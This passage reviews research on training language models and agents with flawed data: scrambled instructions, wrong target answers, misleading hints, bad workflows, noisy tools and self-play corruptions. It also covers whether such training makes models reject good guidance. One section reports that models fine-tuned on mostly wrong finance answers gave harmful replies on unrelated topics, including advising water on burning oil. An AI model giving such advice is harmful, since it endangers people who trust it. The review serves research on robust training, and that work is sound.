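Instruction tuning, which most released models have undergone, is close to large-scale training on clean data. If it makes models fragile, flaws should hurt a tuned model's performance more than that of its base model, the pretrained version before tuning. In the available evidence, garbled instructions in the training data did little harm and sometimes helped, but wrong answers could teach a model to give wrong answers.

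### Scrambled instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned four base models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The training data contained about 123,000 instructions with responses. The researchers altered the instructions in six ways:

- deleting short function words such as "the" and "of";
- shuffling a quarter of the words;
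- deleting a quarter of the words;
- replacing a quarter of the words with a small language model's guesses;
- inserting guessed words;
- misspelling a quarter of the words.

For example, an altered instruction might read "following the Summarize paragraph" instead of "Summarize the following paragraph". The target responses stayed the same. The researchers trained separate copies of each model with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions altered, then altered the same shares of the instructions in three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult reasoning tasks).

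The table gives the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on BIG-Bench Hard when it reasoned step by step and when it answered directly.

| Answer style and tuning | Original instructions | All instructions altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, untuned | 66.7 | 54.9 | 11.8 |
| Step by step, clean tuning | 66.8 | 50.6 | 16.2 |
| Step by step, half-noisy tuning | 67.0 | 54.8 | 12.2 |
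| Direct, untuned | 31.0 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Direct, clean tuning | 50.5 | 43.2 | 7.3 |
| Direct, half-noisy tuning | 50.2 | 41.9 | 8.3 |

With step-by-step answers, clean tuning made the model more fragile by both measures. Its score with altered instructions fell by about 4 points, and the drop caused by the alterations grew by about the same amount. Half-noisy tuning prevented nearly all of this harm without lowering the score on the original instructions.

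The order changed when the models answered directly. Clean tuning tripled the score with altered instructions and more than halved the loss from altering them, and the model tuned on half-noisy data did slightly worse than the one tuned on clean data. The untuned model probably did badly because it didn't answer in the expected form. The 72-billion-parameter base model scored 82.7 when it reasoned step by step but 26.4 when it answered directly, less than the much smaller model. Tuning on any of the data raised its direct score to at least 66.5.

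An older experiment supports this explanation. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a small model on one example from each of several hundred tasks. On new classification tasks, the share of its answers that were allowed labels rose from 27% to 97%. Its accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, about the same as guessing at random among the allowed labels (42.6%). A model can therefore gain a lot from instruction tuning without getting any better at understanding instructions.

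Clean tuning lowered Qwen's step-by-step score with altered instructions, but raised that score by 1.5 to 2.7 points in the other three models, where half-noisy tuning gave almost the same scores as clean tuning. Across both answer styles on BIG-Bench Hard, clean tuning lowered the score with altered instructions in one of eight comparisons and widened the loss from altering the instructions in three. On MMLU, fully noisy tuning beat clean tuning by at most 1.4 points, in the larger Llama model.

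Qwen's 4-point drop is much larger than the spread between repeated runs, which was about half a point. But the runs seem to repeat only the test, not the training, since the spread was often zero when the instructions were unaltered. Repeating the training might have given a different drop.

The GSM8K results are harder to use. The untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 79.9% of the problems with no instructions altered, 12.5% with a quarter altered and 42.7% with all of them altered. The score should not more than triple when the remaining instructions are altered too. The numbers would roughly fit a fault that marked every unaltered question in the partly altered run as wrong, so the partial-noise results are best set aside.

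### Why scrambled words are not false content

Training a model on scrambled instructions, paired with responses that carry out their intended meaning, teaches it to work out what the writer meant and do it. A false manual is a different problem because its meaning is clear but the agent should not act on it. A model trained on scrambled instructions might even follow wrong directions more faithfully, since it could understand them despite spelling mistakes.

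Some alterations do remove necessary content. One BIG-Bench Hard question asks which sentence has the correct adjective order. Replacing "correct" with "following" makes the reader guess the question, and a Llama model tuned on fully noisy data chose the wrong sentence. Training a model to answer such an instruction correctly rewards guessing, just as training on complete tasks does. Alajrami and colleagues did not measure whether noisy tuning made models less willing to ask for clarification or decline.

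The wording of the instructions may matter little in training because models learn mostly from the responses. Alajrami and colleagues also tuned the smaller Llama model on instructions with all the words shuffled. On unaltered tests, it scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 after tuning on the original wording, differences small enough to be chance. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) trained models on responses alone, and they still learned to follow instructions. This suggests that they had already learned during pretraining how requests and responses go together.

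Kung and Peng tested something closer to flawed guidance. Each of their prompts contained a worked example, and in one version of the training data they replaced it with one whose answer was wrong, but kept the target answers correct. With up to 50 training items per task, the model trained on this version did almost as well on new tasks as the model trained with correct examples, and with 200 it did slightly worse. But when the test prompts contained wrong examples, every model did worse than with correct ones, including the model trained on wrong examples.

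### Misleading prompts in earlier models

An earlier study, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), had models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The text around the sentences varied. It could be, for example, a sensible question, an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes, or a misleading question about whether the passage was sports news. Models learned as fast from irrelevant prompts as from sensible ones. Most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading prompt, but often not with another.

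The answer words mattered much more than the prompts. When the researchers swapped the targets, so that the right reply was "no" if the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" if it didn't, one model's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points lower. The swap was consistent, so the model could have learned it, but it conflicted with the meanings the model had already learned.

A model that makes little use of its prompt can look more robust than it is, because flaws in the prompt have little effect on it. Larger models and more tuning have not removed this problem. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) cites tests in which even large instruction-tuned models failed to follow simple instructions to change their answers.

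### Small constraints on tuned models

Instruction tuning can also make a model depend on a familiar way of responding. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave models 40 requests for explanations, advice or analysis, with and without a small restriction such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o rated the two responses side by side for comprehensiveness, each out of 10. The table gives the averages over eight restrictions.

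| Model | Base model: free → restricted | Tuned model: free → restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.0 → 5.3 (−11%) | 8.3 → 6.8 (−17%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 → 5.9 (−8%) | 8.9 → 6.6 (−26%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8 → 6.2 (+7%) | 9.0 → 4.7 (−48%) |

The tuned version lost more in all three model families. At face value, two of the tuned models still gave better restricted responses than their base versions, while the tuned Qwen model gave worse ones. This comparison is rough because GPT-4o never compared a base model's response with a tuned model's.

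The restricted responses were shorter and contained less information. In a sample from the tuned models, the restricted responses included only about half of the factual claims in the free ones. Ten human raters, who did not know which response was which, also found the restricted responses less informative.

The tuned models could often write a fuller answer under the same restriction. When Llama first wrote freely and then rewrote its response without commas or without "the", it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it followed the restriction from the start. For Qwen, the figures were 59% and 13%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models plan a short response as soon as they read the restriction. A simple statistical predictor could estimate response length from a tuned model's internal state before the model wrote the first word, but the same method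 failed on the base models.

They attribute the collapse to templates learned in instruction tuning. Telling Qwen to leave out opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!" cut its average response from 448 words to 113, which fits this explanation because such openers carry no information. The collapse also resembles Gu and colleagues' result, in which fine-tuned agents did badly when familiar actions were renamed.

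Something other than clean data could still have caused the collapse. The tuned models started with higher scores, so their scores had further to fall, while a base model that ignored the ban would show no drop. Tuning also changed many things at once, often including a stage in which the model learns from people's preferences between responses. The study has no copy tuned on restricted requests paired with full responses, which would show whether more varied data prevents the collapse. Obeying a ban on commas is also not a mistake, because the ban is a legitimate instruction.

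### Wrong answers as training targets

A wrong target answer has a more direct effect, because SFT makes the model more likely to give that answer. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in programming, finance, health and law. Between 10% and 90% of the target answers were wrong, either obviously or subtly. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to about 100 new questions in each field.

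The study's detailed results do not support the claim in its abstract, repeated in news coverage, that 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance. The table gives the percentage of answers that the grader rated poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong data.

| Wrong answers in training | Programming | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
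| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 75% | 90% |

When 10% or 25% of the answers in the training data were wrong, the fine-tuned models gave hardly any more bad answers than the original GPT-4o. The results section of the same study calls the effect of such amounts insignificant. But the number of excellent answers fell. In finance, it dropped from 89 for the original model to 16 for the model trained with 10% wrong data.

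The wrong answers may not have caused that drop. Excellent answers in finance stayed between 14 and 17 as the share of wrong data rose from 10% to 50%, which would be odd if the errors were responsible. Fine-tuning on any answers plainer than GPT-4o's own could have had the same effect. The study can't rule this out because its "100% correct" point is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, rather than a model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

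A simple calculation helps to explain why the damage appears so suddenly. Suppose a share *w* of the training answers to some kind of question is wrong, and the model gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. The average loss is

−(1 − *w*) log(1 − *p*) − *w* log *p*,

which is lowest when *p* = *w*. So a model that fits the data perfectly would give wrong answers as often as the data does. But Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at a setting that picks the most probable next token every time, which favours the majority. Wrong answers would then stay mostly hidden until they outnumbered correct ones, or somewhat later if the model already knew better. If so, a model trained on 25% of wrong answers could look sound in this test and still give bad advice at a setting that allows more variety.

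Training on wrong answers can also affect a model's replies on topics that the training data never covered. When 90% of the finance answers were subtly wrong, the grader rated 39% of the model's replies to unrelated questions as harmful, compared with 23% when the errors were obvious. One fine-tuned model recommended pouring water on burning oil. The effect on unrelated topics nearly vanished once half of the training answers were correct, and the models trained on programming errors never showed it.

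### Wrong solutions that still teach

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, include the control that the GPT-4o study lacks. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to GSM8K problems. A program inserted errors into some of the solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and usually carried each error through to the final answer. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 43.6% after training on correct solutions and an average of 13.8% after training only on corrupted ones. It had solved 22% with a single attempt before fine-tuning, so training on corrupted solutions made it worse.

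RL on the original problems, with a reward for correct answers, repaired the damage and brought the model's accuracy to about 60% whatever share of the earlier solutions had been wrong. When RL followed training on only eight three-line examples with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, accuracy reached 69%, compared with 35% for RL alone. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, while RL taught it to reason. RL of this kind requires a reliable way to check answers, which is harder to find for financial or medical advice than for arithmetic.

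Other experiments found almost no harm from wrong solutions, even without RL. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, which produced about 22,000 attempts with correct final answers and 26,000 with wrong ones. Models trained only on the wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained only on the correct ones. They also improved on the problems they had been trained on with wrong solutions. One model's accuracy on those problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for a copy trained on correct solutions.

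Other studies report similar results. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a student model scored 50.3% after training on another model's wrong solutions and 53.5% after training on its correct ones. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found that 50 wrong solutions drew out a base model's reasoning about as well as 50 correct ones. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), solutions written by a model, even those with wrong final answers, can be better training data than correct solutions written by people.

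The difference probably depends on how much of each response is wrong and whether the same error recurs across responses. A long solution may contain hundreds of sound steps and one slip. SFT trains the model to imitate all of it, so the model mostly learns good method. Slips also tend to differ between attempts, so the model rarely practices any one mistake. In the financial advice, the error was the main content of the answer. Misra and colleagues inserted one type of error at a time, in a fixed position, which made the error easy to learn.

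### Keeping the flaw out of the response

Flawed inputs can therefore be useful in training data if the responses are correct, as in Wang and colleagues' training on bad workflows, but a model can learn the flaws in its training responses.

The mild effect of wrong mathematics solutions is weak evidence that developers can safely let an agent write its own demonstrations from flawed manuals. If the agent obeys the manuals, its mistakes share a pattern because each comes from trusting the manual over the evidence. They are more like the repeated errors that Misra and colleagues describe than scattered slips in arithmetic. Checking that each demonstration reaches the goal removes runs that fail because the agent obeyed the manual, but misses those in which it follows a false step and succeeds by luck.

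## Training on flawed guidance: method, amount and cost

Developers can train an agent on flawed guidance, as long as the target answers or rewards still favour the right outcome. In most experiments, this raised the agent's score when guidance was flawed. The main danger is over-rejection, in which the agent stops using good guidance too. The worst case occurred when all the training guidance was bad, and the same researchers prevented over-rejection by mixing in good guidance.

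### Bad workflows with correct solutions

After testing released models on Box²-Bench, Wang and colleagues trained two open models to resist bad workflows: Qwen3-4B on mathematics and Qwen3.5-9B on shopping tasks in WebShop. The mathematics training had four steps:

1. Qwen3-8B attempted each of 2,060 problems 16 times, and the researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer.
2. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, read each problem and its correct solutions and wrote two five-step workflows. One summarised a correct approach, and the other developed a plausible mistake. Neither could reveal the answer.
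3. For SFT, the researchers put the problem and the bad workflow in the prompt and used a correct solution as the target. They had 2,555 examples of this kind.
4. For RL, the model attempted problems with bad workflows and earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever use it made of the workflow. The researchers used only the 111 problems that the SFT model solved in some attempts but not in others.

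The WebShop training followed the same plan. Each action in a successful purchase became a separate SFT example, for a total of 8,203, and RL used 139 tasks. The training included no good workflows, so the tests with good workflows measure how the models handle a kind of guidance they were not trained on.

| Task and training | No workflow | Good workflow | Bad workflow | Good compared with none | Bad compared with none |
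|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, untrained | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| AIME 2026, SFT | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| AIME 2026, SFT then RL | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% | +6.7 | −16.7 |
| WebShop, untrained | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% | +10.4 | −9.8 |
| WebShop, SFT | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| WebShop, SFT then RL | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% | +2.8 | −1.2 |

On AIME 2026, bad workflows lowered the score by 20.0 points before SFT and by 6.7 after it. Good workflows raised the score by 13.3 points before SFT but lowered it by 3.3 afterwards. After RL, good workflows raised the score by 6.7 points, and bad ones lowered it by 16.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model that it can override guidance, and that RL then restores its use of good guidance.

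The AIME test is too small to support much of this. It has 30 problems, so 20 points is six problems and 3.3 points is one. After RL, the model solved three more problems with good workflows than it had after SFT and three fewer with bad ones, which could easily be chance. The drop with bad workflows is hard to explain otherwise, since RL rewarded the model only for succeeding with bad workflows.

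WebShop is better evidence because it has 500 test tasks. There, SFT nearly doubled the score with bad workflows, from 15.4% to 30.2%, and lowered the score with good ones by only 2 points. The SFT model scored between 30% and 34% whether its workflow was good, bad or missing, so it had mainly learned to rely less on workflows of any kind. RL did not restore the benefit of good workflows, which stayed at 2.8 points.

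Both models also got better without a workflow, so some of the improvement came from practice at the tasks. In mathematics, the target solutions came from a larger model than the one being trained, which may also have helped. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole WebShop result, since SFT added 14.8 points with bad workflows and only 5.6 points without any. But Wang and colleagues didn't train another copy of the model on the same solutions with good workflows, or with none. A copy trained with good workflows would have almost directly tested the question that Fu and colleagues left open.

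The researchers also tried an RL reward equal to the model's score with a bad workflow minus its average score on the same task without one. Neither reward was consistently better, which is unsurprising because the subtracted average was the same for every attempt at a task and so didn't change how the attempts ranked.

### Why bad workflows alone can't teach selective reliance

Training only on bad workflows, whether by SFT or RL, can't distinguish a model that rejects bad advice from one that ignores all advice. Both models write the correct solution in SFT and earn the same rewards in RL. Only training data that included good workflows could distinguish them.

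If the guide is always wrong during training, the agent loses nothing by always ignoring it, just as it loses nothing by always obeying a guide that is always right. In the two-action model from earlier, an agent whose guide always recommends the wrong action can succeed every time by doing the opposite. An agent that learned this rule would do worse with good guidance than with none.

In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) describe a case that looks similar. They gave models 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no added text, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. A hint might be a note from an answer key or a reply on a forum. They then trained two models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give a preferred response than a rejected one. The preferred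 response was a correct solution, and the rejected one was a wrong solution that the model had written after a misleading hint.

One form of the training used only prompts with misleading hints. The other, SCOPE, used the same response pairs but divided the prompts equally among the four versions.

| Model and training | No hint | Correct hint | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5% | 78.5% | 54.4% |
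| Llama-3.2-3B, misleading hints only | 70.9% | 56.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, equal mixture | 72.0% | 80.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 98.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading hints only | 91.7% | 95.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, equal mixture | 95.0% | 98.1% | 80.7% |

After training only on misleading hints, Llama scored 14.5 points lower with a correct hint than with no hint, as if it had learned to avoid whatever answer a hint suggested. Qwen lost 2.7 points with correct hints and about as much without any hint, so it had not become especially prone to reject them.

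The equal mixture protected both models from misleading hints about as well as the one-sided training did, although only a quarter of its prompts contained such hints. It also preserved the benefit of correct hints. However, a balanced mixture may not be enough with every training method. When Sun and colleagues used SFT on the same mixture, Llama's score with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 73.5%.

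Gains from this sort of training can also be small. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) describes using RL to teach a model to pick out sound facts from search results that also contained misleading text. The improvements were modest and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Advice from other agents and from memory

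Wang and colleagues also tested whether training on bad workflows changed how models handle other kinds of unreliable information. In the first test, four agents sharing one model worked on the 30 AIME problems and could read one another's answers. They had five rounds per problem, or 150 in all. The untrained agents succeeded in 27 rounds, the SFT agents in 34, and the agents with both SFT and RL in 28.

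The clearest change was in how agents revised their answers after reading another agent's. The untrained agents corrected two wrong answers and spoiled two right ones. The SFT agents corrected 11 and spoiled one, and after RL the agents corrected five and spoiled three. These counts come from only 30 problems, but the SFT result is at least encouraging, because an agent that ignored its peers would not have corrected anything after reading their work.

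In the second test, the WebShop models answered 30 questions three times each, with a short note from memory in the prompt. The note either contained the answer or had one false detail that pointed to a wrong answer. The models could check the note by searching an archive.

| Training | No note | Correct note | False note | Searched the archive, given a false note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 95.6% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
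| SFT | 28.9% | 92.2% | 14.4% | 72.2% |
| SFT then RL | 25.6% | 94.4% | 13.3% | 74.4% |

The trained models still relied on correct notes, so they had not learned to reject all outside information. But they were hardly better at resisting false notes. SFT raised the number of right answers with false notes from nine to 13 out of 90. The models searched more often after training, and every right answer with a false note followed a search, but most searches didn't lead to a right answer. The archive was evidently hard to use, which limited the benefit of searching more. The untrained model searched it every time it had no note and was still right only 21% of the time.

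### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

The second method, which Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) call NoisyAgent, trains agents in an environment where only some attempts contain flaws. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, they used it to train Qwen3 models by RL on service tasks such as returning goods to a shop, ordering a delivery or booking a trip.

A language model supplied user noise and tool noise similar to the kinds in AgentNoiseBench. The user's underlying goal stayed the same, so the researchers could still score each attempt by whether the agent achieved it. The flaws were in the conversation and tool results, not in a manual, so the experiment covers a broader kind of clean training than the one Fu and colleagues ask about.

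The agent makes several attempts at each task, some with noise and some without. As in GRPO, each attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with those of other attempts, but Chen and colleagues compare each attempt only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean.

Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four clean attempts and one of four noisy ones. If all eight attempts formed a single group, every success would have an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. When clean and noisy attempts form separate groups, a success gets +0.58 if clean and +1.73 if noisy, and a failure gets −1.73 if clean and −0.58 if noisy. The agent therefore learns most from the unusual results, and training doesn't penalise it heavily for failing when noise made the task hard.

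The difficulty rises as the agent improves. Training starts with clean attempts only. The researchers then track

Δ = success rate in clean attempts − success rate in noisy attempts,

which is the loss from flaws, measured during training. When Δ falls below 5 points, they make the noise more severe and increase the share of noisy attempts, up to half.

### How much noisy training adds to clean training

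Chen and colleagues also trained copies of each model by RL without noise. They trained one of these copies with GSPO, the RL algorithm that NoisyAgent builds on, so comparing it with NoisyAgent isolates the effect of the noise and its schedule. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in two of the six test areas.

| Area and training | Score without noise | Score with noise | Loss in points | Proportional loss |
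|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, untrained | 35.3% | 24.1% | 11.2 | 32% |
| Retail, clean RL | 46.5% | 31.8% | 14.7 | 32% |
| Retail, NoisyAgent | 47.6% | 36.4% | 11.2 | 24% |
| Delivery, untrained | 13.8% | 11.8% | 2.0 | 15% |
| Delivery, clean RL | 21.3% | 16.0% | 5.3 | 25% |
| Delivery, NoisyAgent | 22.3% | 21.5% | 0.8 | 3% |

In retail, clean RL raised the score with noise by almost 8 points. The loss in points grew from 11.2 to 14.7, but the proportional loss was unchanged, so here too, whether the agent became more fragile depends on the measure. In delivery, both kinds of loss grew, although the score with noise still rose.

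The researchers tested two model sizes in six areas, which gives 12 comparisons of this kind. Clean RL raised the score with noise in all 12. In ten of them it raised the score without noise by more, so the loss in points from noise grew, and in the other two the loss stayed the same. The proportional loss clearly increased in only three. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent.

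NoisyAgent scored higher than clean RL in all 12 comparisons, with and without noise. Without noise, it led by 0.5 to 3 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise makes tasks harder in a useful way, by giving the agent practice at clearing up ambiguities and recovering from errors.

In one retail task, a user asked to return a keyboard and a mouse from two separate orders while the tools produced errors and corrupted data. The untrained agent found both orders and confirmed the request, but then started recommending desk lamps and never made the return. The agent trained with noise made both returns. The researchers report the same pattern in 78% of the 23 tasks in this area where their agent succeeded and the untrained one failed. This analysis doesn't include the agent trained by clean RL, so training without noise could account for some of the difference.

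The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench itself, which many of the same researchers built, so the results don't establish that the agent would handle a flaw it had never encountered, such as a false manual.

Meituan, where several of these researchers work, has applied the same idea to a much larger model. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), training with gradually increasing noise left scores on standard tests about the same or slightly better and made scores under noise much better.

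### When there is too much noise

Noise can also prevent an agent from learning the task. In the delivery area, Chen and colleagues trained other copies of Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed.

| Training | Score with noise | Score without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean RL | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Mixed attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
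| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |

The copy trained with noise in every attempt did worse than the copy trained without noise, even in the noisy test. It barely beat the untrained model in either test, so it had learned little about the tasks. Raising the difficulty gradually mattered much less than including clean attempts. Removing the clean attempts may also have disrupted the schedule, which needs them to measure Δ.

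The likely reason is that too few attempts succeeded. The untrained model already failed most of these tasks without noise, and a model learns nothing from an RL group in which every attempt fails. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives the same explanation for a similar result. In that experiment, researchers trained agents with tools that failed at random, then tested the agents with tools that always worked. Occasional failures during training did little harm, but agents performed clearly worse when 10% of tool calls had failed during training.

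When a task needs many calls, the share of flawed tasks can be much higher than the share of flawed steps. If an agent makes 20 calls and each fails independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If each call fails with a probability of 1%, the chance is about 18%.

When the tasks are short, an agent can learn even if all of them contain flaws. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B after RL on tool-use tasks. The first was a public model that other researchers had trained on clean tasks only. Zhou's team trained the second with about half of the tasks altered and the third with all of them altered. The three versions solved 63.8%, 65.8% and 64.3% of unaltered test tasks respectively, differences small enough to be chance. On altered tasks they solved 40.4%, 46.1% and 46.3%. Altering about half of the training tasks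 therefore gave almost all the benefit, and altering the rest caused no clear loss on unaltered tasks.

These tasks mostly required choosing one correct tool call, and the model solved 61% of the unaltered ones before training. It would often have succeeded even with a misspelled request or a misleading tool description, so RL had successes to reinforce. An agent that seldom completes a long task even without such flaws probably needs more practice on unaltered tasks before it trains on flawed ones.

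### Training a model against its own corruptions

The third method removes the need for someone to write the flaws. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, had one model play two roles. As the polluter, it inserts mistakes into a piece of reasoning, and as the agent, it tries to reach the right answer anyway. The method, GASP, works as follows:

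1. The researchers choose a mathematics problem that the model solved in all four of four attempts, so that any later failure is probably due to the inserted mistake.
2. The model writes a correct solution. The researchers cut it off at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters of its length, and take the next tenth or so as the passage to corrupt.
3. The polluter edits that passage so that it still reads naturally but contains a false statement, such as 10 − 1 = 8.
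4. The agent continues from the corrupted passage. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right, and the polluter earns 1 if the answer is wrong.
5. Training improves each role in turn, so the agent faces harder corruptions as it gets better at repairing them.

At first, the agent almost never recovers. If it recovers once in a thousand attempts, a group of 64 attempts has only a 6% chance of containing a success. The researchers therefore show the model the original and corrupted passages side by side and ask it to write a short repair. They then train it to produce that repair when it sees only the corrupted passage. They phase out this extra training towards the end.

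The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. GPT-5 wrote the corruptions for the test.

| Training | Problems solved after a corrupted passage |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Self-play without repairs | 34.4% |
| Self-play with repairs by GPT-5 | 46.4% |
| Repairs by the model, polluter not trained | 40.2% |
| Repairs by the model, GPT-5 as polluter | 83.0% |
| Full GASP | 85.7% |

Training the model on its own repairs worked much better than training it on GPT-5's. Li and colleagues explain that the model already gives its own wording a fairly high probability, so training has less to change. GPT-5's repairs also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions more than its own repairs did.

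The result with GPT-5 as polluter suggests that the quality of the corruptions matters more than whether they adapt to the agent. An untrained polluter was much less effective than one that learned during training, but GPT-5, which did not learn, was almost as effective as the one that did. Developers who already have a strong model to write plausible mistakes may therefore gain little from self-play.

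The trained model also became better at finding mistakes in solutions it had not written. It identified the first wrong step and explained the error in 72.7% of cases, up from 16.2% before training. This task is closer to judging a manual, but the prompt asked the model to look for mistakes. Jaiswal and colleagues found that models can recognise bad advice when asked about it and still follow it while doing a task.

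Some of the gains probably don't come from better reasoning. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 22% of commonsense questions with small wording changes correctly before training and 96% after. The first score is about what it would get by guessing among five options, although it had answered the original versions correctly four times out of four. A capable model shouldn't lose nearly all its ability when a question changes slightly, so the low starting score may be partly due to other problems, such as answers in the wrong format or answers that ran past a length limit. The same problems could have lowered the starting scores in the other tests.

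The self-play agents also received no manual and took no actions in an environment. The corrupted passage appeared as part of the model's own reasoning, so the experiment most resembles those in which agents recover from mistakes in their own history. After GASP, Qwen3-8B corrected 10.7% of its own real mistakes, up from 4.2% before, compared with 85.7% of inserted errors. The real mistakes came from problems it had failed by itself, which were harder for it than those in the corruption test. Even so, the difference suggests that repairing an inserted error is much easier than finding a mistake that comes from a gap in the model's own knowledge.

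### The cost when guidance is correct

The methods differ in how much they reduce performance when the guidance has no flaws, but the researchers also measured that reduction in different ways. The table gives changes in percentage points for one example of each.

| Training and test | Compared with | Good conditions in the test | Change in good conditions | Change under flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
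| Bad workflows, SFT, AIME | Untrained | Good workflow | −10.0 | +20.0 |
| Bad workflows, SFT then RL, AIME | Untrained | Good workflow | 0.0 | +10.0 |
| Bad workflows, SFT then RL, WebShop | Untrained | Good workflow | −0.8 | +15.4 |
| Misleading hints only, Llama | Untrained | Correct hint | −22.1 | +8.9 |
| Equal mixture of prompts, Llama | Untrained | Correct hint | +1.5 | +8.7 |
| NoisyAgent, Qwen3-8B, retail | Clean RL | No noise | +1.1 | +4.6 |
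| GASP, Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Untrained | No inserted text | +8.8 | +78.5 |

NoisyAgent and GASP appear to have no downside, but neither test could have detected over-rejection. NoisyAgent's noise-free test shows whether an agent can still do its job when users and tools are reliable, but not whether it would use a good manual, because it isn't given one. GASP's clean test contains only the question, so a model that had learned to distrust every partial solution would do just as well on it. A proper test would give the model a correct partial solution and measure whether it still helps. Only Wang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested the trained models with correct guidance, and both found some cases of over-rejection.

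Almost any practice at a task will raise a model's scores in good conditions, so comparing it with an untrained model hides part of the loss from training on flawed guidance. On WebShop, the score with good workflows fell by only 0.8 points after training, but the score without a workflow rose by 6.8, so good workflows now added 2.8 points instead of 10.4. GASP does not compare its model with one trained by ordinary RL on the same problems, which might have improved as much on clean questions. NoisyAgent makes the stricter comparison with clean RL, so its small gain without noise is more convincing.

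Training on flawed guidance can also make an agent's replies longer. In the noisy retail tasks, Chen and colleagues' agent made fewer tool calls than the agent trained by clean RL (11.4 per task instead of 13.7) but wrote about twice as much. It also wrote about twice as much without noise. The researchers see this as clearer communication, but longer replies take more time to read and cost more to produce.

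### How much bad guidance to include

The share of flawed data varies widely across these experiments. Lv and colleagues got their best results when they altered 30% of the demonstrations, and Song and colleagues taught three models to decline using data in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. SCOPE used misleading hints in a quarter of its prompts, and NoisyAgent allowed noise in up to half of the attempts. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a single flaw may affect one step of a long task or make the whole task impossible.

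The best share of flawed guidance also depends on how often guidance will be wrong in use. Suppose the agent in the two-action model trains with guides that are wrong half the time. Its own evidence is right 80% of the time, so it learns to trust that evidence whenever the two conflict. If it still does so with guides that are right 95% of the time, it will complete about 33% of its five-step tasks, compared with about 77% if it followed the guide. A developer who fills half of the training data with bad manuals could therefore make an agent worse if nearly all the manuals it later uses are sound.

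Real agents can partly avoid this drawback, because they can often tell from a manual's content whether it is reliable. An agent that learns to notice when an instruction mentions a missing button or a distance that doesn't match the map can reject that instruction and still follow the others. The share of bad guidance then matters less, because the agent no longer relies on how often manuals were wrong in training. Manuals with obvious mistakes would teach this poorly, because the agent could learn to look only for those.

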